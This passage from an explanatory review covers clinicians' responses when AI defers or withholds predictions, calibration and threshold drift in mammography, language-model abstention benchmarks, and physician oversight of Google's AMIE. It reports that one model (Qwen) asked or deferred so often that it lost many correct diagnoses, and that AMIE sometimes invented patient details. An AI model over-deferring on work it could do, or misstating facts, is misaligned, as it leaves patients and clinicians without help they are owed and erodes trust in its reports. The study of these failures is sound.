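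Jabbour and colleagues call the first group "AI-experienced" and suggest that they may better understand AI's weaknesses. But the survey asked only whether they had ever interacted with "a clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple drug interaction warning, so some may never have used AI at work. They were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Being a physician probably does not explain the result, since the miss rate for physicians as a whole was 11 points higher when the AI deferred, about the same increase as for physician assistants and nurse practitioners.

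Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all scores visible and 1.27 with some withheld. These differences may be partly because clinicians saw the AI cases later. Clinicians may have taken the deferral notice as a sign of difficulty, but it did not make them more accurate.

### Why a missing score might look like a low one

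Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. One is that clinicians took the notice to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by asking each clinician in the selective prediction group what a deferral meant before the AI cases began. Clinicians could continue only after choosing the correct answer, that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But people can pass such a test and still react differently when they see a blank beside two numbers.

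The diagnoses fit this explanation fairly well. When the AI deferred, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real cases than they did without AI, as they would if some of them read the notice as "no". The treatment decisions fit less well, because unnecessary treatment did not fall below its level without AI.

The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to think something more likely because it comes to mind easily. The screen might show scores for heart failure and COPD but, for pneumonia, only a notice that the AI is withholding its advice. The clinician would then think of heart failure and COPD more easily, and either could explain the patient's breathlessness.

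The existing data could help distinguish these explanations. If visible scores draw attention away from the hidden condition, clinicians should miss it more often when another condition has a high score. If clinicians read the notice as "no", they should miss it about as often regardless of the other scores.

### A better result with wildlife photographs

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, a deferral notice improved people's decisions. Participants recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The table shows how often they were right. The right-hand column is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

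| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants who knew the AI had deferred inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not record how long participants took.

Showing the prediction did harm even though the researchers had chosen the photographs so that it was right exactly half of the time. When participants were told nothing about deferral, a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. The photographs that the model got wrong also tended to be harder for people. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 50.5% of those photographs, compared with 66.3% of the ones the model classified correctly. A correct prediction therefore often matched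 what they already thought, while a wrong one came when they were unsure and easier to sway.

Several differences could explain why the notice helped here and apparently did not help in Michigan. Each photograph involved one question, so participants had no neighbouring scores to distract them. They had also practised on ten photographs with the model's help, including one that the model got wrong, whereas the clinicians saw only an explanation and a worked example. Finally, the main wildlife results combine missed animals with false sightings, so the balance between the two kinds of error could have shifted without showing in those results. The balance did shift in Michigan, although diagnostic accuracy hardly changed between no AI and deferral.

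Participants in the wildlife experiment saw the four messages in random order, so tiredness cannot explain the differences between messages. But they already knew about the AI when they judged the photographs without any message, so their 58.4% is not quite an unaided result. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their findings to hold for every task or level of expertise. When two people who worked with these photographs professionally took the same survey, both did better with the deferral notice, but the effect of showing the prediction varied.

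### Hiding advice in simulations

Brown and colleagues, whose simulation for emergency departments appears in the first section, built on a 2023 study of knee scans. In that study, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 readings, it led a clinician to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. These were almost half of the 290 remaining errors.

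The researchers then simulated hiding the AI's answer on 16 scans where its score was intermediate. They replaced each clinician's AI-assisted diagnosis with the one the same clinician had made without AI. Misleading cases fell from 132 to 77, while mistakes corrected by the AI fell only from 833 to 806. Total errors fell from 290 to 265.

The 25 errors avoided are spread over 640 readings of the 16 scans, or about 4 in every 100. This gain would disappear if a notice made clinicians 4 percentage points less accurate on those scans than they were without AI. In the Michigan study, diagnostic accuracy was 1 or 2 points lower with the notice than without AI, depending on the version of the paper, and treatment accuracy was 7 points lower. The knee researchers also chose the range of scores from the same readings they used to estimate the benefit, which tends to make a strategy look better than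 it is.

Brown and colleagues' simulation suggests that hiding advice helps mainly when clinicians are better than the model. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinicians deciding whether to discharge emergency patients had an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.814 for the model. Showing them every prediction lowered the combined AUROC to 0.814, while the best method of hiding some predictions raised it to 0.914. For triage, where the model was more accurate than clinicians, hiding predictions made the combined result worse. Even for discharge, the gain over clinicians alone was less than 0.01, so a small adverse reaction to missing advice could reverse it.

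Brown and colleagues propose a trial that would test the assumption behind their simulation. It would have three groups, in which clinicians would see advice for every patient, for some patients, or for none. Adding a fourth group, in which the software hides some predictions without displaying a notice, would help show whether clinicians react to the notice or to the missing prediction.

### A display that says when to rely on the AI

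Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography display presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference that labels the reliability of each prediction. A "rule-in" zone marks positive predictions as reliable, and a "rule-out" zone marks negative ones as reliable. For predictions in the uncertain zone, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

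| | Unaided | Standard AI | Three-zone display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of women with a clear result who do not have cancer. Specificity did not differ significantly between the three ways of reading. Hall gives the display's sensitivity as 95% in the body of the article and 93% in its summary.

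This is a large improvement, but the test did not resemble ordinary screening. When radiologists read without help, a third of the women they cleared had cancer, so cancer must have been extremely common among the selected mammograms. The results also combine all three zones, so they don't show how radiologists read mammograms with uncertain predictions. Much of the gain could come from radiologists trusting the predictions labelled as reliable. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital who worked on the study, said the display needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

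The labels could also make radiologists look less carefully at mammograms in the rule-out zone. Researchers could measure this by comparing how many cancers radiologists miss in that zone with and without the labels.

### How much can the response to deferral change?

In the 1,000-case example from the second section, the AI defers 250 cases to a clinician, who gets 20 of them wrong. The AI makes 12 errors on the other 750. The table shows how the total number of errors changes with the clinician's accuracy on deferred cases.

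| Clinician's errors on the 250 deferred cases | Total errors in 1,000 cases | |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23 | |
| 20 | 32 | No response to deferral |
| 30 | 42 | |
| 34 | 46 | Same as the clinician alone |
| 40 | 52 | Same as the AI alone |

The top row applies the 3.5-point improvement from the wildlife experiment. Ten extra errors, or 4 in every 100 deferred cases, would remove most of the gain over the clinician alone. The clinician would still do 750 fewer readings, and a hospital short of staff might accept that result.

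Whether the system is worthwhile depends on how the Michigan figures are applied. Treatment errors there rose from 38% without AI to 45% with the notice, a relative increase of about 18%. If the clinician's 20 errors also rose by 18%, the total would be about 36 and the system would still be worthwhile. If the clinician's error rate instead rose by 7 percentage points, as in Michigan, the total would be about 50, worse than using no AI. Neither method is clearly right. The example also uses case routing, in which a clinician would not see the AI's scores for other conditions beside the notice.

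If the notice led the clinician to raise five fewer false alarms and miss five more patients, the total would still be 32, but most patients would consider that result worse.

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article cited by Jabbour and colleagues, Azad, Krumholz and Saria call deferral a "first-class safety mechanism". This view has good support, since the Michigan clinicians made their worst decisions when they saw the AI's bad predictions. But a deferral protects the patient only if the clinician then decides well, so developers should test the decisions clinicians make after a deferral as carefully as they test the model.

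### What the notice should say

For now, the two experiments support telling people when the AI has deferred and hiding its prediction. The evidence for hiding the prediction is stronger, since showing it made decisions worse in both experiments. The evidence for telling people comes only from the experiment with wildlife photographs, because the Michigan clinicians were always told about the deferral when the prediction was hidden.

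The message "The model defers to you" makes clear that clinicians must decide, but it doesn't explain what the missing score means. That explanation appeared before the first AI case, although clinicians could go back to it. A notice such as "Pneumonia not assessed. This is not a negative result" would explain the missing score within the case itself. No one has compared the two wordings, but an online experiment like Michigan's could do so cheaply by assigning them at random.

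A more informative notice could report how often past patients with the same deferral had the disease. If 40% of them had pneumonia, a clinician would be unlikely to find the notice reassuring. But that figure is a kind of prediction, and clinicians might give it too much weight for a patient who differs from the average.

Another option is to hide all of a patient's scores whenever one is unreliable, so that the visible conditions do not draw clinicians' attention away from the hidden one. Based on the Michigan figures, this would probably lose more correct decisions than it gained. For the 23 patients affected, it would remove 41 mostly correct predictions as well as the 28 bad ones. If each of those 41 predictions raises treatment accuracy by the average 7 points, clinicians would make about three fewer correct decisions without them. Even if hiding everything restored their unaided accuracy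 on the other 28, they would regain only about two.

Software could also require clinicians to record their own estimate for the deferred condition before choosing a treatment. But clinicians in the Michigan survey had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions in every case, and they still missed more treatments when the AI deferred. Reminding clinicians to consider the condition may therefore not be enough unless the reminder also corrects what they think the notice means.

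### Training for deferral

Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might prevent the extra misses by teaching clinicians to keep considering a condition after the AI defers on it. Clinicians in the study had only a brief introduction, in which they read an explanation, saw a mock-up of the tool identifying objects in a photograph, and answered the question about deferral. They never practised on a patient or learned whether their decisions were right.

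Training could instead give clinicians a series of deferred cases and tell them the correct diagnosis after each one. The series should include plenty of patients who have the hidden condition, particularly those for whom the AI shows a high score for something else. Clinicians would then see that a deferral does not rule out disease. The smaller effect among clinicians who had used decision support is only a weak reason to try this, since the groups differed in other ways.

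General warnings are unlikely to be enough. Before the knee study, the researchers showed clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on answers with low confidence. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterward denied that it had misled them.

Hospitals therefore cannot judge such training by asking staff whether it helped. They would need to compare missed diagnoses and missed treatments on deferred cases before and after the training, and include a group that received no training. They should also count unnecessary treatments, because clinicians could reduce their misses by treating every patient whose case the AI defers.

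## Language models that must answer, ask or defer

In a difficult case, a conversational language model can ask for a missing fact before answering or deferring. If it defers, it can send the clinician a summary or an argument along with the case. But it has no single reliable score to compare with a threshold, so developers often let the model choose whether to answer.

### Several measures of confidence

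Developers can ask a language model to state its confidence, read the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, or train a second model on its internal activity. These measures can disagree about the same answer. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) compared two of them for a model that reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and looks for stenosis, a narrowing of the spaces around the nerves. The average gap between the model's stated probability and how often stenosis was present was 0.27. For a probability calculated from the model's internal activity, the gap was 0.01. About 95% of the answers were "no stenosis", so these averages mostly reflect the easy negatives. With more weight on the other answers, the gaps were 0.23 for the stated probability and 0.08 for the calculated one.

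A hospital that rents a commercial model usually cannot read its internal activity and may not get its word probabilities either. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their tests because the company does not release those probabilities. The hospital may then have only the confidence the model states, which Omar (2025) found hardly differs between right and wrong answers, even in the most accurate models. A threshold on such a score would withhold many right answers for each wrong one it stopped.

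A model's stated confidence may also fail to show when a patient is unlike any in its training data. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave confident recommendations for such patients, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

Newer models still perform worse than specialists. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. The score combines accuracy with confidence, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from overconfidence.

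### Three choices instead of two

Yang and Wu tested how models choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's record, which made 200 situations. The instructions did not include how much of the record was missing. A model that chose to ask then saw a list of the remaining questions and picked one. After receiving the answer from the patient's record, it had to diagnose or defer.

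The table shows each model's first choice.

| | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with complete records, they disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients. A hospital that replaced Gemini with GPT could send clinicians 17 times as many cases with the same instructions. Some of the difference may be because GPT ran with its reasoning switched off.

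Qwen asked for more information on half of the 50 patients whose complete record it already had. Gemini did so for 6% and GPT for 2%. Qwen could not tell from its input that the record was complete, and a real patient can nearly always answer another question. But when the researchers offered Qwen only two options, diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed 44 of the 50 patients and got 35 right. So for at least 10 of the 25 patients it asked about, Qwen could make the correct diagnosis from the same record.

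Qwen's questions did not clearly improve its diagnoses either. In the 105 situations where there was still something to ask, Yang and Wu compared the fact Qwen chose to ask about with one picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its chosen fact and 57% after the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. When it did, it was right 65% of the time after its chosen fact and 67% after the random one.

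#### Wrong diagnoses prevented, right ones lost

The next table compares Qwen's final results under the two sets of options, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Coverage | 68.5% | 54% |
| Selective risk | 23% | 28% |

With three options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, either by deferring or by getting the diagnosis right, but it also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. Losing about three correct diagnoses to prevent one wrong one could be worthwhile, since a clinician may well diagnose those cases correctly and a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than an extra review.

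However, Qwen also made at least 12 new wrong diagnoses. Overall, it made 2 fewer wrong diagnoses and 27 fewer right ones. Withholding 29 of its original 137 diagnoses at random would have been better, removing about 7 wrong and 22 right ones on average. The study is too small to show that the third option was worse than random withholding, but it gives no sign that the option helped Qwen choose which cases to leave to a clinician.

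Wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28 in cases with incomplete records, where asking should help most. They fell from 9 to 2 in cases with complete records, half of which ended in a question that had no answer. A model that could ask several questions might do better than one limited to a single question. The dataset doesn't specify when a clinician should take over, so the study cannot show which deferrals were appropriate.

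### Exam questions with no right answer

Qwen held back too often when given three options, but on exam questions language models more often answer when they should not. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MedQAbstain, from standard multiple-choice medical questions. They removed the right answer from each and added the option "I abstain", which the instructions described as a safety-critical decision. State-of-the-art models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. Training may explain this, because most exams score a wrong guess no lower than a blank.

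To build the MedAbstain benchmark, Machcha and colleagues took questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They kept the answers but used GPT-4.1-mini to identify and delete the details needed to choose one. They then tested open and closed models, including GPT-4.1 and several versions of Qwen, with and without an option to abstain.

Giving the models an option to abstain generally increased their uncertainty much more than deleting essential facts did. Neither larger models nor instructions to reason step by step reliably improved abstention. Qwen's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, made it slightly less likely to abstain.

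In a smaller check, human reviewers judged that abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of the questions with missing facts. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where it should have. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would then have abstained on 7 questions, 5 of them appropriately.

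Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, which is true mainly because it rarely abstains at all. A model that abstained on 7 of these questions at random would be right about 78% of the time, so the check gives no evidence that this model could tell which questions lacked essential facts. However, seven abstentions are too few to rule out that it could.

Models abstain more readily in other settings. In Yang and Wu's study, Qwen abstained on 29 of 50 patients when it had only a quarter of each patient's record and could either diagnose or abstain. The options offered and their wording therefore help to set a language model's operating point, much as a threshold does for a model that outputs a score. A hospital that edits the instructions should test the system again, as it would after changing a threshold.

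### Handing over the reasoning with the case

Strong and colleagues designed a system they call guided deferral. The language model reads a medical report, estimates the probability of a disorder, and gives its main reason for and its main reason against the diagnosis. If the probability is close to 50%, the system defers to a person, who receives the report along with the model's estimate and reasons. The researchers compare this to a doctor consulting a colleague.

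Twenty biomedical researchers who did not specialise in spinal disorders took part in a test of the guidance. Each judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain, about 5% of the test set, and answered before seeing any guidance. Participants whose answer differed from the model's then saw the guidance and could change their answer, while the others moved on to the next case.

All 20 participants were more accurate with guidance than alone, and on average they were also more accurate than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply accepting its answer whenever it disagreed.

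Guided deferral shows people the model's opinion on the cases where that opinion is least reliable, which brings back some of the influence that withholding advice was meant to remove. In the experiments described earlier, uncertain predictions made radiologists less accurate, and predictions on deferred photographs made volunteers less accurate. Presenting reasons on both sides may reduce this effect, but no one has compared that approach with a plain deferral notice.

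The pilot also limited the influence of the guidance by asking participants to answer before they saw it. A hospital that sent the guidance along with the case would lose that protection. Strong and colleagues say that clinicians would need education about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first opinion one sees. Even in the pilot, a participant who made the same mistake as the model got no prompt to reconsider.

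It is also unclear whether the reasons themselves helped. Each question had two possible answers, so telling participants that the model disagreed also revealed its answer. A comparison group told only of the disagreement would have shown what the reasons added. The participants were not specialists, and a spinal radiologist would probably benefit less.

### When a physician must approve the plan

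A model can also collect the facts and leave every diagnosis and treatment decision to a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis. This version interviews the patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. A second component checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains such advice.

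After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can read the whole conversation and edit the note and the message, then approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. Although AMIE formally defers every decision, the physician receives a complete draft answer, so this workflow carries the same risk of over-reliance as other language-model advice.

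The study used 60 invented cases played by actors. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced physicians also interviewed the actors under the same rules. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

Reviewing a case from AMIE took about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, though the comparison is rough because the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. AMIE's notes were longer than those written by people and took slightly longer to review. In later interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians described editing the notes as mentally demanding.

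The reviewers approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, with or without edits. In 27 of the 60 cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit the message. But independent physicians judged that the reviewers had failed to edit 26 of the messages appropriately, and the reviewers had approved at least 22 of those. Some of these judgements may reflect differences of opinion about wording or follow-up rather than dangerous errors. Still, a high approval rate is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

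The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. There was little room for improvement, because AMIE's first diagnosis was already right in 82% of cases. Edits to notes written by people improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. In one such error, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

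Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs listed for each case, more than either human group, although even a good clinician would not ask about all of them. A physician can check the note against the conversation but cannot tell from it how the patient would have answered a question that AMIE never asked. The reviewers could not contact the patient directly and told the researchers they wanted more ways to follow up.

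Every reviewer who diagnosed a case from AMIE's interview also saw its proposed diagnosis, so the study cannot show how much AMIE's draft changed their judgement. Hiding the diagnosis and plan until physicians had written their own would test this, but it would save them less time.

#### One hundred real patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different version of AMIE at a primary care clinic. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, with a warning to discuss them at the appointment. The clinician received the conversation and a summary, including the possible diagnoses, but not AMIE's treatment plan.

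A supervising physician watched each chat live and never had to stop one. Supervisors stepped in with remarks in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The sample is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems, although two patients turned out during the chat to be pregnant or to have a mental health problem.

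AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. But the clinicians could read the list before making their own diagnosis. AMIE tended to be more accurate for the 52 patients whose final diagnosis was not confirmed by a test. These patients may have had simpler illnesses, or the list may have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers later used to judge it. Randomly withholding the list from half of the clinicians would help separate these explanations.

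In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the summary or the conversation before the appointment. A workflow that depends on a physician's review therefore has to reserve time for it.

Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe two less demanding arrangements. With Mo, a health chatbot, a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. ASHABot, which advises community health workers in India, sends nurse-midwives only the questions it cannot answer, and they vote on a reply. This takes much less of their time, but it depends on the chatbot detecting when it cannot answer, which models did poorly in the abstention benchmarks.

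## Checks on a running system and the return to full human review

A deferral rule that worked in a study can fail later because a hospital buys a new scanner, a manufacturer updates its image software or the mix of patients changes. Researchers call such changes "distribution shift". The model may still rank sick patients above healthy ones, but its scores move relative to the thresholds, so clinicians receive too many cases or too few. Other failures are harder to notice, because the model does not defer a case when its prediction is wrong but its confidence score is high.

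### One threshold, three machines

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The AI scored each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a single threshold of 23 for the whole programme, then a separate one for each machine.

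| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of double reading without AI | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

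If the programme had used the shared threshold for case routing, radiologists would have read nearly one in four examinations from the Siemens machines but only one in 20 from the Philips machines. The AI would have cleared 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, and it would still have cleared 8 with a separate threshold. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few images from these machines, and they suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some equipment. The numbers of cancers are small. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, so the separate thresholds would probably perform worse in practice.

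A software update alone can have a similar effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK programme in which the AI recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold and 13.0% after local calibration. The rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) cite a similar case, possibly the same one, in which people could hardly see the change in the images. They audited 498 UK mammography systems of seven models and found two to seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model. A threshold that suits one clinic may therefore not suit another with the same model.

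*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that needs no diagnoses. It assumes that a new scanner should produce the same spread of scores as the old one. If 10% of examinations scored above 0.6 on the old scanner and 10% score above 0.8 on the new one, the method converts a new score of 0.8 to 0.6. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from 1.30 to 1.65, where 2 is perfect. On two others, the sum hardly changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between the two measures. About 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough.

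The correction can do harm if the patients have changed too. If a clinic starts screening women with a higher risk of cancer, more patients should have high scores. The correction would lower those scores until only the usual share remained above the threshold, and the AI might then clear some women with cancer. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate.

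### Confident errors and unequal benefits

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined how withholding a model's least confident answers affects different groups. One of their five datasets contained chest X-rays, which the model checked for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain this fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness doctors may not yet have noticed.

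Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the model answered fewer cases. In the X-ray data, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In a dataset of sentence pairs, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each answer a "margin", which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Deferral removes the answers with margins near zero. If a group's margins form a bell curve centred above zero, most of the remaining answers are correct. If the curve is centred below zero, the model is wrong more often than right, and deferral leaves an even larger share of wrong answers.

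The invented example below has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom belong to a group that the model handles badly. In it, clinicians are right about 80% of the patients in each group, including those the model defers.

| | Other patients | Badly served group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Model confident and right | 700 | 15 |
| Model confident and wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Deferred | 170 | 55 |
| Model's accuracy if it answers every case | 90% | 40% |
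| Model's accuracy on the cases it answers | 96% | 33% |
| Errors if clinicians decide every case | 180 | 20 |
| Errors with deferral | 64 | 41 |

The hospital would probably call the system a success because total errors fall from 200 to 105, even though errors in the smaller group double. Jones and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so their results do not show how often this happens to patients once clinicians have handled the deferred cases.

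They found a partial remedy. When they trained models to reduce errors in whichever group had the most, instead of on average, deferral improved accuracy for every group. This method requires developers to know the groups in advance and label them in the training data. A label for ethnicity would not have revealed the problem in the Swiss programme, where the badly served group was women whose clinic had a Philips machine.

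Later evidence from breast screening is more reassuring, although it does not test deferral, because the AI gave an answer on every mammogram in the analysis. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no consistent pattern of disadvantage. But some groups were very small, and women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers between them. The researchers estimate that a reliable check needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, which they equate to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the study's own rate of about 8 such cancers per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

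### A trial that no patient notices

In a silent trial, the AI scores new patients while clinicians work as usual without seeing its output. The same study of Google's system included a silent trial at 12 London screening sites in two services. The researchers had set the thresholds with data from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, they found that the AI was recalling far too many women, so they adjusted the thresholds.

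| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. The first service narrowly met this target after the adjustment, but the second missed it by more than 3 points. One correction may therefore not be enough, and a hospital should repeat the comparison before the AI goes live. The researchers attribute the shift partly to newer machines and a different mix of cases. The human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women since the earlier data were collected, so the standard for judging the AI had changed.

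Silent trials reveal a bad threshold quickly, but they take much longer to measure missed cancers. The London trial lasted about two months and included 73 cancers found at screening. If an AI caught 66 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 81% to 95%. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer trial in Birmingham, in which an AI ran silently for eight months and staff reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the human readers. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer.

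A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians respond to deferral, because no one receives a deferred case. A hospital could follow the trial with a short period in which the AI defers cases as planned but clinicians still read everything, then compare their decisions on deferred cases with those from the silent trial.

Someone has to keep the thresholds up to date after the trial. Eisemann and colleagues report ten software updates during PRAIM, including three new versions of the AI models. A programme could require every new machine or software version to score several hundred examinations silently before it closes any case.

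Separate thresholds can confuse radiologists who see the raw scores. A score of 20 would count as suspicious on the Swiss programme's Philips machines but normal on its Siemens ones. Blum and colleagues warn that radiologists unaware of this may dismiss a real finding because its score looks low. Showing only the category, or converting all scores to a common scale, would avoid the problem.

### Excluded patients and lost deferrals

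The model should not be used for some patients. In the London trial, Google's system excluded women with breast implants, and examinations with missing views, extra views or images that were too small. Two human readers would still review these cases. Based on the counts in the study's larger analysis of past screening, these exclusions applied to about 7% of women. Software should check these rules before it calculates a score, much as COMPOSER checks for unfamiliar patient data, because a busy clinician may not notice that a reassuring score came from an unsuitable image.

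Hospitals also have to plan for the work that exclusions create. One Swiss screening site had a machine that was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, and the AI could not process another 485 examinations from the rest of the programme. If a hospital has already cut staff to match the expected coverage, patients whose examinations are excluded may wait longer than they would have without AI.

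Every deferred case needs someone responsible for it. In London, the AI typically returned its result 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took about two days. But eight of the nine screening services the researchers interviewed used paper to show which reading step came next, and the NHS's screening software could not record the AI's results automatically. So the AI's software could mark a case as deferred without the case appearing on anyone's list.

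To prevent this, the software should assign each deferral to a named clinician or rota, set a deadline that suits the condition, and name a second person to take over if the deadline passes. Counting overdue deferrals each day would also show whether the threshold sends clinicians more cases than they can handle.

### How many closed cases should people check?

No clinician reviews a case that the AI closes, so the first sign of a mistake may be a lump that the woman finds herself. The study of Google's system followed women for 39 months to count missed cancers, because the UK screens women every three years. In that time, an AI that cleared 57% of examinations at a typical PRAIM site would close about 45,000 more examinations. Follow-up also depends on good records, and the researchers found that local databases sometimes omitted cancers diagnosed between screenings.

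Radiologists can find errors sooner by auditing a random sample of the closed cases, but these errors are rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations rated normal, or about 0.17 per 1,000, and this count excludes any cancers they missed.

If an audit of n examinations finds no cancers, the "rule of three" puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, at a true rate of 3/n, the chance of finding no cancers is about 5%. An audit of 3,000 examinations that finds none therefore shows only that the rate is below 1 per 1,000, a limit almost six times PRAIM's figure of 0.17 per 1,000. To show that the rate is below 0.17 per 1,000, radiologists would have to read about 17,500 examinations and find no cancers.

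Even a system that performed as well as in PRAIM would almost certainly fail that test. At 0.17 per 1,000, an audit of 17,500 examinations would find three cancers on average, and would find none only one time in 20. A more useful audit would test whether the rate has risen. In about 52,000 examinations, a programme would expect nine cancers at the PRAIM rate, and could raise the alarm at 15 or more. This would detect a doubling of the rate about four times in five, and would give a false alarm about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed.

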